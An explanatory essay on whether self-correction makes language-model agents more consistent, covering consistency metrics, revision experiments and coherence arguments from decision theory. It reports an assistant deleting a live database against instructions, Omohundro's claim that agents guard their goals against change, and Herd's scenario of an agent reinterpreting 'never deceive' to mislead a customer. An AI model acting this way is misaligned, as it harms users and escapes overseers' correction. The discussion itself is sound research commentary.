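# Whether reflection and self-correction make language-model agents more consistent

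## What consistency and self-correction mean for a language-model agent

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, for instance by searching the web, editing files or sending messages. People now use these agents to write code and answer customers, but the agents are often inconsistent. An agent may answer the same question differently on two days, ignore a limit it wrote down ten steps earlier, or make a series of choices that no single set of priorities could explain. A popular remedy is self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its own output. Researchers disagree about whether this makes agents more consistent, partly because they use both "consistency" and "self-correction" to mean several different things.

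### From text to action

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

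Even with random sampling turned off, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to arithmetic. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. But once a run picks a different token, the model generates the rest of its output from a different text.

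Each token depends on the text so far, so a model can also use its own writing to work out an answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the simple example of a car park with 3 cars in it where 2 more arrive. Before answering "5", the model writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5. This written working is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones), to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

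The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends that answer line by line. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

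Either sort of model becomes an agent when it is run inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls. If the model writes a request to run a test on some code, for example, the scaffold runs the test, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. An ordinary model keeps nothing between calls except what the scaffold passes back to it, so an agent can review only the parts of its history that the scaffold includes in the text.

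### Three kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some papers define it narrowly to suit their task, and some don't define it at all. The survey separates logical consistency, such as treating a statement as true and its negation as false, from informal kinds, such as holding to the same moral values in different situations. Because an agent acts over time, it is more useful to ask which things have to agree with each other.

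Consistency can mean agreement between runs of the same task. A shop's agent lacks it if it approves a customer's refund and then refuses an identical request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides this agreement into three measures. Outcome consistency is whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, trajectory consistency is whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, and resource consistency is whether its runs use similar amounts of time and money. To compare the order of actions, the paper counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, then divides by the length of the longer list. If one run goes "search, read, edit, test" and another goes "search, edit, test", the distance is one deletion out of four, or 0.25, and the consistency is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.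 An agent could issue the right refund ten times through ten different sequences of actions, which would be fine for the customer but would make the agent harder to audit.

Consistency also means agreement within a run, both between one step and the next and between the agent's actions and its stated goal. An agent lacks it if it notes that a trip must cost less than £400 and nine steps later books a £520 flight. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, use the term "unfaithful reasoning" for a conclusion that does not follow from the chain of thought before it. In a small example of clashing steps from the riddle, the reasoning model writes, just before choosing the coffee bean, that the pencil and the candle fit well, but gives a reason that counts against them. Its final answer is still right. Clashes between action and instruction can do more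 harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit, a coding company, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Such lapses seem more likely in longer runs, and Bengio and colleagues note that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks grow longer.

Agreement between choices, or preference coherence, is the degree to which an agent's separate choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. For example, someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea has made choices that no ranking of the three drinks can fit. This person might make the same three choices every morning, so repeating the test would show perfect agreement between runs, and no single choice is a mistake on its own. The inconsistency can be detected only by comparing the choices with one another.

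*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to moral judgements. It asks a model three questions about one scenario, translates the answers into formal logic, and checks each pair for contradiction. This is not quite a test of preference coherence, because it compares what the model states rather than which outcomes it picks.

### Consistency without correctness

A model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent. The standard measures build this in. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at some task, the variance of its pass-or-fail record is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1, which leaves

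outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is then averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. One that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. An agent that improves from one success in ten to five in ten on every task therefore drops from 0.64 to 0. It counts as less consistent, although any sensible user would still prefer it.

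Other measures can give different scores for the same results. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), which tests models on code for cloud computing, measures consistency as 1 minus the gap between an agent's best and worst scores on a task. Nine passes and one failure score 0 by this measure and 0.64 by the formula above. Both measures depend only on whether each attempt succeeds, so ten different wrong answers count as fully consistent.

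Measured consistency also depends on how behaviour is described. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), six agent systems scored between 0.07 and 0.83 under one description of behaviour, and between 0.28 and 0.54 under another. A claim that some method "improves consistency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure.

Consistent error occurs in practice as well as in the formulas. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) sorts questions by how often its models got them right. Among the hard questions, there were 61 cases in which a model behaved in much the same way on every run, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words, so roughly 36 of the 61 were wrong, which is still more than half. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that they are correct,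 even though correct runs must agree when a question has a single right answer.

Majority voting can make a model more consistent but less accurate. The method, which Wang and colleagues introduced as "self-consistency", samples several answers independently and keeps the most common one. It rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. When that holds, voting improves both consistency and accuracy. But if a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a vote over 101 independent samples will return the wrong answer about 98% of the time. Runs then agree more often, while accuracy falls from 40% to about 2%.

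### Who supplies the feedback, and when

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-correction as usually having three stages: the model gives an initial response, something produces feedback on it, and a model refines the response. Some methods skip the explicit feedback and go straight to a new version. The paper does not count majority voting as self-correction because it involves no review. Reflection is text in which a model reviews what it has already written or done. It can supply the feedback, but it leads to a correction only if a model then makes a revision.

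The most important difference between methods is the source of the feedback.

| Source | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The model rereads its answer and writes a critique | Nothing from outside |
| Another copy of the model | A second copy criticises the first copy's answer | A fresh sample, but no new facts |
| Tools or tests | A program runs the code and returns an error message | Evidence the model did not produce |
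| People | A customer writes that the refund went to the wrong account | Facts and wishes the model may lack |
| Oracle label | The experimenters' software checks the answer against the key | The known right answer |

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave the name "intrinsic self-correction" to the case in the top row, where a model revises its own output with no new information from outside. Tools, people and oracle labels provide external feedback. Another copy of the same model is a borderline case, since it may sample a better line of reasoning but has no information that the first copy lacked. An improvement that depends on external feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*.

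Oracle labels can inflate the measured gains from self-correction. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues describe, the software compares each answer with the key and stops the revision as soon as the answer is right, so a correct answer can never become a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, each answer marked wrong also rules out an option, so even random guessing would improve. The method also has little practical use, since anyone who already has the key has little need for the model.

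Kamoi and colleagues discuss how tools can make the comparison between a first answer and a revision unfair. If a model can use a search engine while revising but not while writing its first answer, any improvement may come only from the search engine.

Revision can also happen at different moments. Pan and colleagues distinguish correction in training, correction during generation and correction after the output is complete, and agents make it worth adding a fourth, between attempts:

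- Within an answer, a reasoning model may write a step in its chain of thought, find fault with it and replace it before giving any final answer.
- After an answer, a user or a scaffold can ask the model for a critique and then for a new version.
- Between attempts, an agent that has failed at a task can write a note on what went wrong and start again with the note in its text.
- In training, developers use feedback to change the model itself, so that later answers differ from the outset.

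The source of a correction and its timing can combine in almost any way, and training slightly blurs the line between them. For example, a reasoning model may have learned to check its work from rewards that depended on an answer key. When it later rechecks a sum without help, the correction is intrinsic, even though the model learned the skill from external feedback.

### The question in dispute

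These distinctions affect what reflection could achieve. When an agent contradicts itself within a run, the evidence may be in the text the model reads. The £400 limit and the £520 booking are both there if the scaffold has kept them. Disagreement between runs is harder to reduce, because one run doesn't normally contain the others. Reflection can reduce it only indirectly, by steering runs that began differently towards the same result. For preferences, the effect of reflection depends largely on whether the scaffold shows the model its earlier choices.

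Researchers disagree about whether self-critique can remove an agent's inconsistencies or only restates them. Optimists argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, so a second pass can catch mistakes made in the first. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can do this unaided if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is 0, while Stav and colleagues think it depends on what role a second pass can play in the task. Sceptics, including Huang and colleagues, ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one in the first place. The same model produces the answer and the critique, using the same sampling, so the critique may repeat the mistake in new words or replace one arbitrary answer with another.

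## Why a reflecting agent might remove its own inconsistencies

Optimism about self-correction predates today's language models. Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that intelligent systems will find ways to improve themselves and will want to become more rational. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) made a related argument about preferences in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Both start from the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses things it values. An agent that can examine its own preferences would therefore have a reason to make them consistent, even if nobody asked it to.

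The argument is meant to apply regardless of how the agent works internally. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about his paper, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He applied his conclusions to both neural networks and theorem provers.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It holds A and ten dollars, and it will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader makes it three offers.

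| Trade | Item held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap A for B | B | $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap B for C | C | $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap C for A | A | $7 |

The agent now has the item it began with and is three dollars poorer. If the trader keeps going, the agent will run out of money after ten swaps. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

These trades, like the circular choices between tea, coffee and juice, fit no ranking, so no utility function can explain them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. Yudkowsky, whose version of the story uses pizza toppings and a single penny, says the agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy does strictly better. Here the better strategy is to refuse every trade and keep the ten dollars.

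An agent can lose in this way without an obvious cycle. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then swaps one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she gave 4 apples for each orange she got and accepted fewer for each one she gave up. A coding agent could do the same with time and money. If it spent $4 to save a minute at one step and gave up a minute to save $2 at another, it would finish no sooner and have $2 less.

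When outcomes are uncertain, similar reasoning leads to expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A fair coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5. A coherence argument is the claim that an agent must either act as if it maximises expected utility or risk losing things for nothing.

Outside pressure can remove some of these weaknesses. Omohundro notes that rivals in a market have an incentive to find an agent's irrational habits and take its money, and that natural selection works on animals in a similar way. But rivals can exploit only the weaknesses they have found. He expects an AI that examines its own structure to consider every possible weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

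The money pump argument correctly shows that an agent with a stable circular preference can lose money for nothing if it will pay for each swap, but Omohundro concludes more from it than that. Researchers would have to measure whether a given language model has such preferences and whether it would notice them. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, rather than proofs of one.

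### Three conditions for a repair

An agent that loses out because of an inconsistency can fix it only if it detects the conflict, cares about removing it, and makes the change last. The classical argument mostly assumes these abilities, but a language model may lack any of them.

Detecting a circular preference means comparing choices that the agent may have made far apart. Ten options give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three that could form a cycle, while 100 options give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A program could check a complete list of choices quickly, but a scaffold rarely gives a language-model agent such a list. The agent also can't normally inspect its weights, the numbers set by training that determine what it tends to choose. Omohundro's agent studies its own design, whereas a language model mostly has to infer its preferences from a record of its behaviour, much as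 an outsider would.

Random sampling makes it harder for an agent to detect circular preferences in itself. Pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that picked at random would look circular one time in four. To tell a real circular preference from chance, the agent would have to face the same choices repeatedly and remember the results. If the cycle turns out to be chance, the agent has no circular preference to repair, though it could still reduce the variation in its choices. Some researchers suspect that such variation, rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, causes many of the failures in capable systems. They call this the hot mess hypothesis.

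The agent in the money pump might not meet the second condition, caring, because it approved of every trade. It lost three dollars, but by its own standards it also made three improvements, and it isn't obvious why the loss should count for more. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this to buying a return flight. The traveller pays and ends up back at home with less money, but isn't worried because they wanted the trip. An agent that pays to go from A to B to C and back to A might likewise value the whole sequence.

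Any behaviour fits some utility function, since a function can give the highest score to whatever the agent did. An observer therefore can't show that an agent is inconsistent without assuming something about what it wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that coherence arguments apply only to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

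It is unclear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A shop's agent that loses three dollars loses the shop's money, so the loss may not motivate the agent to become more consistent. Developers can train a model to value consistency, and users can ask for it, but the motive then comes from them rather than from the loss. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* raises the more general question of why a program would reflect on its goals if its designers never gave it explicit ones and it just happens to make intelligent decisions.

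An agent that wants to avoid losing money may still reasonably leave an inconsistency in place if removing it would cost more than it saves. Suppose the inconsistency loses the agent $3 in one of every 10,000 transactions. The average loss is $0.0003 per transaction, so spending one cent to review each transaction would cost about 33 times as much as it could save. Omohundro's proviso about cost covers this case, and Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But the proviso makes the argument hard to test, because its defenders can say that any remaining inconsistency wasn't worth removing.

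A language model probably differs most from the agent in the classical argument in whether its changes last. Omohundro reasons that a system that improves its own algorithms performs better forever after, which is why it would put so much effort into changing itself. A language model that notices a conflict in its chain of thought changes only the text in its current context. The next conversation starts with the same weights, which produce the same tendencies. If the trader returns in 100 separate conversations and the agent spots the cycle only after a full round each time, it will lose $300 in total because it has to rediscover the cycle in every conversation.

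A correction can last beyond the conversation if the scaffold saves a note and shows it to the model later, as in agents with reflective memory. The note helps only when the scaffold retrieves it and the model follows it, and it leaves the old tendency in place. Training the model on corrected choices can change the tendency itself, but developers decide whether and when to do that. A deployed model's position is therefore close to that of humans, who, according to Omohundro, have little power to change their own hardware and rely instead on higher-level methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

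### Can an agent have gaps in its preferences and still avoid losses?

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the claim about losses. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies.

People often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that an agent's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

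- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

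Thornley observes that this theorem doesn't mention traders or losses. Other results do involve sure losses, but he finds that they fall short too. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that must lose money, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley's point about completeness therefore still applies if critics turn from von Neumann and Morgenstern to results like the complete class theorem, as a reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay complains they should.

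Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it has to pick one of the options it faces, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may not sway someone torn between the egg and a long-lost wedding album. Thornley calls this second state a preferential gap. Such gaps make an agent's preferences incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

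A trader might be able to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album in exchange for both, then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but it has no preference between the album and either of them. If it decides each swap by tossing a coin, it will make both swaps a quarter of the time, losing a dollar and gaining nothing.

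Thornley's agent avoids this by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. It now has an even chance of ending up with the album or with the egg and the dollar, and no chance of ending up with the egg alone. The policy never makes it act against a preference, because it had no preference between the album and the egg.

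For the general result, Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will face, and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. He thinks that if the agent lacks that knowledge or ability, its losses may come from ignorance or poor reasoning rather than a defect in its preferences.

The policy also requires memory, which a language-model agent can lose. If the scaffold has dropped the earlier offer from the text, the agent sees only an album and an egg, and it goes back to choosing between them at random. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses without scoring every option on a single scale, but it still has to keep its present choices consistent with its past ones.

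The objection also doesn't save the agent that cycles from A to B to C from being pumped. In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic gives a short proof that if an agent names a price for every possible swap, it can be pumped whenever its payments around some loop of swaps add up to more than zero. For the agent in the table, they add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. It follows that an agent that can't be pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that it rules out only cycles, so such an agent could still have gaps in its preferences.

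The critic also finds the post's title misleading. Plain-English summaries of theorems usually leave out some of the conditions, so on this view the people Thornley criticises were using ordinary shorthand. By the end of the exchange, the two agree on most of the mathematics. They also agree that coherence theorems alone can't show that an AI will have goals.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues, more boldly, that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better even by those preferences if it commits in advance to more complete ones. John Wentworth, who co-wrote it, now thinks he was mistaken to see nothing wrong with an agent with such preferences that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades.

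For example, suppose a travel-booking agent cares about comfort and savings, has no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and refuses any change that makes either one worse. It is offered two changes to a trip. The first adds 5 points of comfort and loses 1 point of savings, and the second adds 5 points of savings and loses 1 point of comfort. The agent refuses both. If it had committed to accepting both, it would have gained 4 points of each. It would then behave as if a point of comfort were worth somewhere between a fifth of a point and five points of savings, which is a first step toward a complete ranking of trips.

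However, the agent loses because it judges each offer alone and rejects any that would reduce either comfort or savings. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could plan for the two offers together, see that accepting both improves comfort and savings, and take them without deciding what comfort is worth in general. The example therefore supports planning ahead more than it supports having complete preferences. Commitments also take effort, and an agent that can't foresee its offers may not know what to commit to.

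### Which preference gives way

Suppose an agent meets all three conditions and tries to repair its circular preference. Yudkowsky points out that three items can be ordered consistently in at least six ways, any of which would stop the money pump. Three of the six require the agent to reverse only one preference.

| Preference the agent reverses | New order, best first |
|---|---|
| A over C | C, B, A |
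| B over A | A, C, B |
| C over B | B, A, C |

Each repair puts a different item on top, and the money pump gives the agent no reason to prefer one repair over the others. Reflection can therefore make the choices within each run more consistent while making the runs less consistent with one another. Before it reflected, the agent made the same circular choices every time, so its runs agreed completely. If each run now picks one of the three repairs at random, the choices within each run fit a ranking, but two runs will agree about any given pair of items only five times in nine.

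Philosophers have long thought about how to choose between ways to repair an inconsistency. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), asked what could justify the rules by which people reason. He answered that people adjust their rules and their particular inferences to fit each other, amending a rule when it leads to an inference they can't accept and giving up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's general principles fit their considered judgements about particular cases.

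Suppose a shop's agent has a rule against refunds after 30 days, but decides that a customer who had been in hospital should get one on day 31. It can become consistent by either adding an exception to the rule or reversing its decision. The customer would prefer the exception, but the shop's owner might not. Reflective equilibrium offers a procedure for working through such a conflict, but people who follow it may reach different conclusions. Someone who starts with bad judgements may also make them fully consistent without making them any better.

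Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) suggests one way an AI might repair inconsistencies in its values. Ngo uses "systematization" to mean the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person who becomes a utilitarian, for example, may start by valuing honesty and kindness separately, then decide that both matter only because they promote wellbeing. That settles conflicts between the two, but it may also commit the person to conclusions they would once have rejected, such as that they should lie whenever lying does slightly more good than harm.

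The shop's agent might likewise merge "be fair to customers" and "protect the owner's money" into "maximise repeat business". It would then refund a dishonest customer who spends a lot but not an honest newcomer. Ngo sees a trade-off between the simplicity of the new values and faithfulness to the old ones. His account is a hypothesis about how AI values might develop, and it doesn't predict how much faithfulness any particular system would lose.

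Omohundro, by contrast, expects agents to protect their goals. He describes a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist might give the goal of burning books. This would be a disaster by the agent's present goals, so it has a strong reason to guard against the change. The reasoning works well for an agent with one clear goal, but an agent whose goals conflict has to decide which of them to protect, and it can't decide that just from wanting to preserve its goals.

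*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes Yudkowsky imagining an AI that at first improves itself haphazardly, perhaps letting its values drift. Once it is clever enough to guarantee the effects of its changes, it fixes its values permanently. If this picture is right, the agent would make some of its most lasting repairs while it was still relatively bad at making them.

### Goals that need interpreting

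Seth Herd applies this line of thought to language models in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Herd argues that agents built on more capable language models may start to reason about their main goals, and may conclude that those goals mean something different from what their developers intended.

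Such an agent could remove an inconsistency by reinterpreting its goals, without rewriting its weights, because developers state many of a model's goals in words that leave room for interpretation. Suppose an agent is instructed to help its users and never deceive anyone, and a user asks it to arrange a surprise party and keep the plan from the guest of honour. The agent could resolve the conflict by deciding that "deceive" covers only harmful falsehoods. That seems reasonable for the party, but if the agent keeps the new reading, it may later tell a customer that a late parcel is on schedule, on the grounds that the truth would only cause worry.

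Herd's scenario makes the three conditions easier to meet than Omohundro's does. The conflict is in the text, where the model can detect it. The model may also have learned from human writing to object to contradictions, since people often criticise one another for them. Whether the new reading lasts depends on whether the scaffold saves the agent's conclusions for later runs to start from. Otherwise, each run may arrive at its own reading, and reflection could make the agent's behaviour more varied.

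Herd's scenario also doesn't require a money pump, since an agent might reinterpret a goal because it found an argument persuasive, without having lost anything. This gives a separate reason to expect reflection to change agents, though not necessarily to make them more consistent. Herd's forecast would be wrong if models rarely questioned their goals unprompted, or if their training kept returning them to the intended interpretation. Researchers could test it by giving an agent the same ambiguous goal many times, with and without memory, and recording which interpretation it acted on.

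## Experiments that ask a model to reconsider its answer

The simplest way to test whether reflection helps is to give a model questions with known answers, ask it to review its replies, and score the original and revised answers. Researchers reported large gains in early experiments of this kind, but many of those gains shrank or disappeared when others took away the answer key or wrote a better first prompt.

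### Self-Refine and a stricter test

Self-Refine, a method that Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, is a form of intrinsic self-correction in which one model writes the answer, the feedback and the revision. A program can then return the revision to the model for more feedback.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included maths, code and dialogue. They concluded that models could improve their own work. In one task, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The share of concepts it covered rose from 44% in first drafts to 67% in revised ones.

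In October 2023 Huang and colleagues ran a similar loop on three sets of questions where earlier papers had reported improvements. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths word problems, CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and their HotpotQA sample has 100 questions that each require several facts. They ran the loop with oracle labels, stopping revision once an answer was right, and again with the model deciding whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

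| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it, though some of the drops were small. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 GSM8K questions, so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell much further, from 62.0% to 36.5%, also on 200 questions.

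In two maths transcripts, GPT-3.5 corrected a mistake on review in one and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other. In the first problem, Christina invites 16 friends, expects a quarter of them to stay away, and buys $2 gift bags for the rest. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absences twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5, and the model correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When the prompt told it to find problems with that answer, it claimed to find a calculation error where there was none, and its revised answer was wrong.

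That prompt implies there is a problem, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral ones. After one round, Llama-2 scored 58.0% on GSM8K when told to verify its answer and explain, and 43.5% when told to report any serious problems. But none of the wordings raised a model's score above its first one.

Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and a request to review the answer pushes the model towards a different option. The collapse is therefore probably weak evidence about the model's common sense. They explain the general result similarly. A model's first answer is already its best response to the question as put, and a request for feedback can only pull it away from that response because the request adds words to the prompt without adding information about the problem. This explanation assumes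 that the first prompt was good and that one pass gets the best out of the model. The second assumption fails for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

### Equal calls and equal prompts

Revision takes more calls to the model than answering once. In these experiments, one round took three calls and two rounds took five. Five calls could instead produce five separate answers for a majority vote, so a fair test should compare revision with a vote that uses the same number of calls.

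Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate improved reasoning on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues repeated their procedure with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full set, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
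|---|---|---|
| 3 | (not applicable) | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate scored higher than a single answer, and voting scored higher still. Increasing the number of responses from six to nine raised voting's score by almost three points but didn't improve debate's. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is another way of reaching agreement among several samples, with the model choosing the winner instead of a simple count. On that reading, debate helped because it provided several answers to choose from, and the copies' criticisms of one another contributed little.

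The prompts need to be comparable too. In the passage-writing task, Self-Refine's first prompt did not clearly require the text to include every concept, while its feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt requiring all of them. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8% of the concepts in one call, compared with 61.1% after seven calls with the original prompts. When they applied the feedback loop to these drafts, coverage fell to 75.1%.

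Kamoi and colleagues found the same weakness in other studies. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained worked examples with the wrong labels, and the first prompts in some studies of removing toxic language didn't ask for harmless text. Real users also write incomplete prompts, so a loop that catches a forgotten requirement can still be useful to them. Kamoi and colleagues accept these comparisons when the question is only how good the final output is. But improving on the answer to a poor first prompt doesn't show that a model can correct its own best work.

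### The arithmetic of revision

Revision changes accuracy only when it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right. For a model whose first answers have accuracy *a*,

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate

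When an answer key is used to limit revision to wrong answers, the harm rate (the share of right answers made wrong) is zero. Without a key, a model that gets 90% of questions right has nine right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could fix. Revision then raises its accuracy only if its recovery rate (the share of wrong answers fixed) is more than nine times its harm rate.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives this formula and the counts behind it for several models. Two of them, both from Meta's Llama family, are useful to compare. The smaller one worked on GSM8K and the larger one on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

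| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, became wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, became right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy before and after | 17.4%, 43.0% | 89.3%, 88.2% |

The two models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy overall because it started at 89.3%, with few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose, while the smaller model started at 17.4%. The formula gives a gain of about 25.6 percentage points for the smaller model (0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191) and a loss of about 1.1 points for the larger (0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054). A model that started at 89.3% with the smaller model's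 rates would lose about 13 points in a single round.

Now suppose that a model revises again and again and that both rates stay the same. Accuracy stops moving when the gains equal the losses, that is, when (1 − *a*) × recovery rate = *a* × harm rate. Solving for *a* gives

settling point = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

Revision raises a model's score if it starts below its settling point and lowers it if it starts above. Llama-3.1-8B would rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, then to about 55% and 60%, and settle near 65%. Llama-3.1-70B would fall from 89.3% to about 86.5%.

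A model's answers can keep changing after its accuracy has settled. At that point, the smaller model would have about 65% of its answers right. In the next round it would change 19.1% of those to wrong answers, which is 12.4% of all answers, and correct 35.0% of the wrong ones, which is also 12.4% of all answers. About a quarter of its answers, or roughly 326 of the 1,319, would therefore switch between right and wrong every round while its score stayed the same. The total number of changes would be higher, since this count leaves out wrong answers that turn into different wrong answers.

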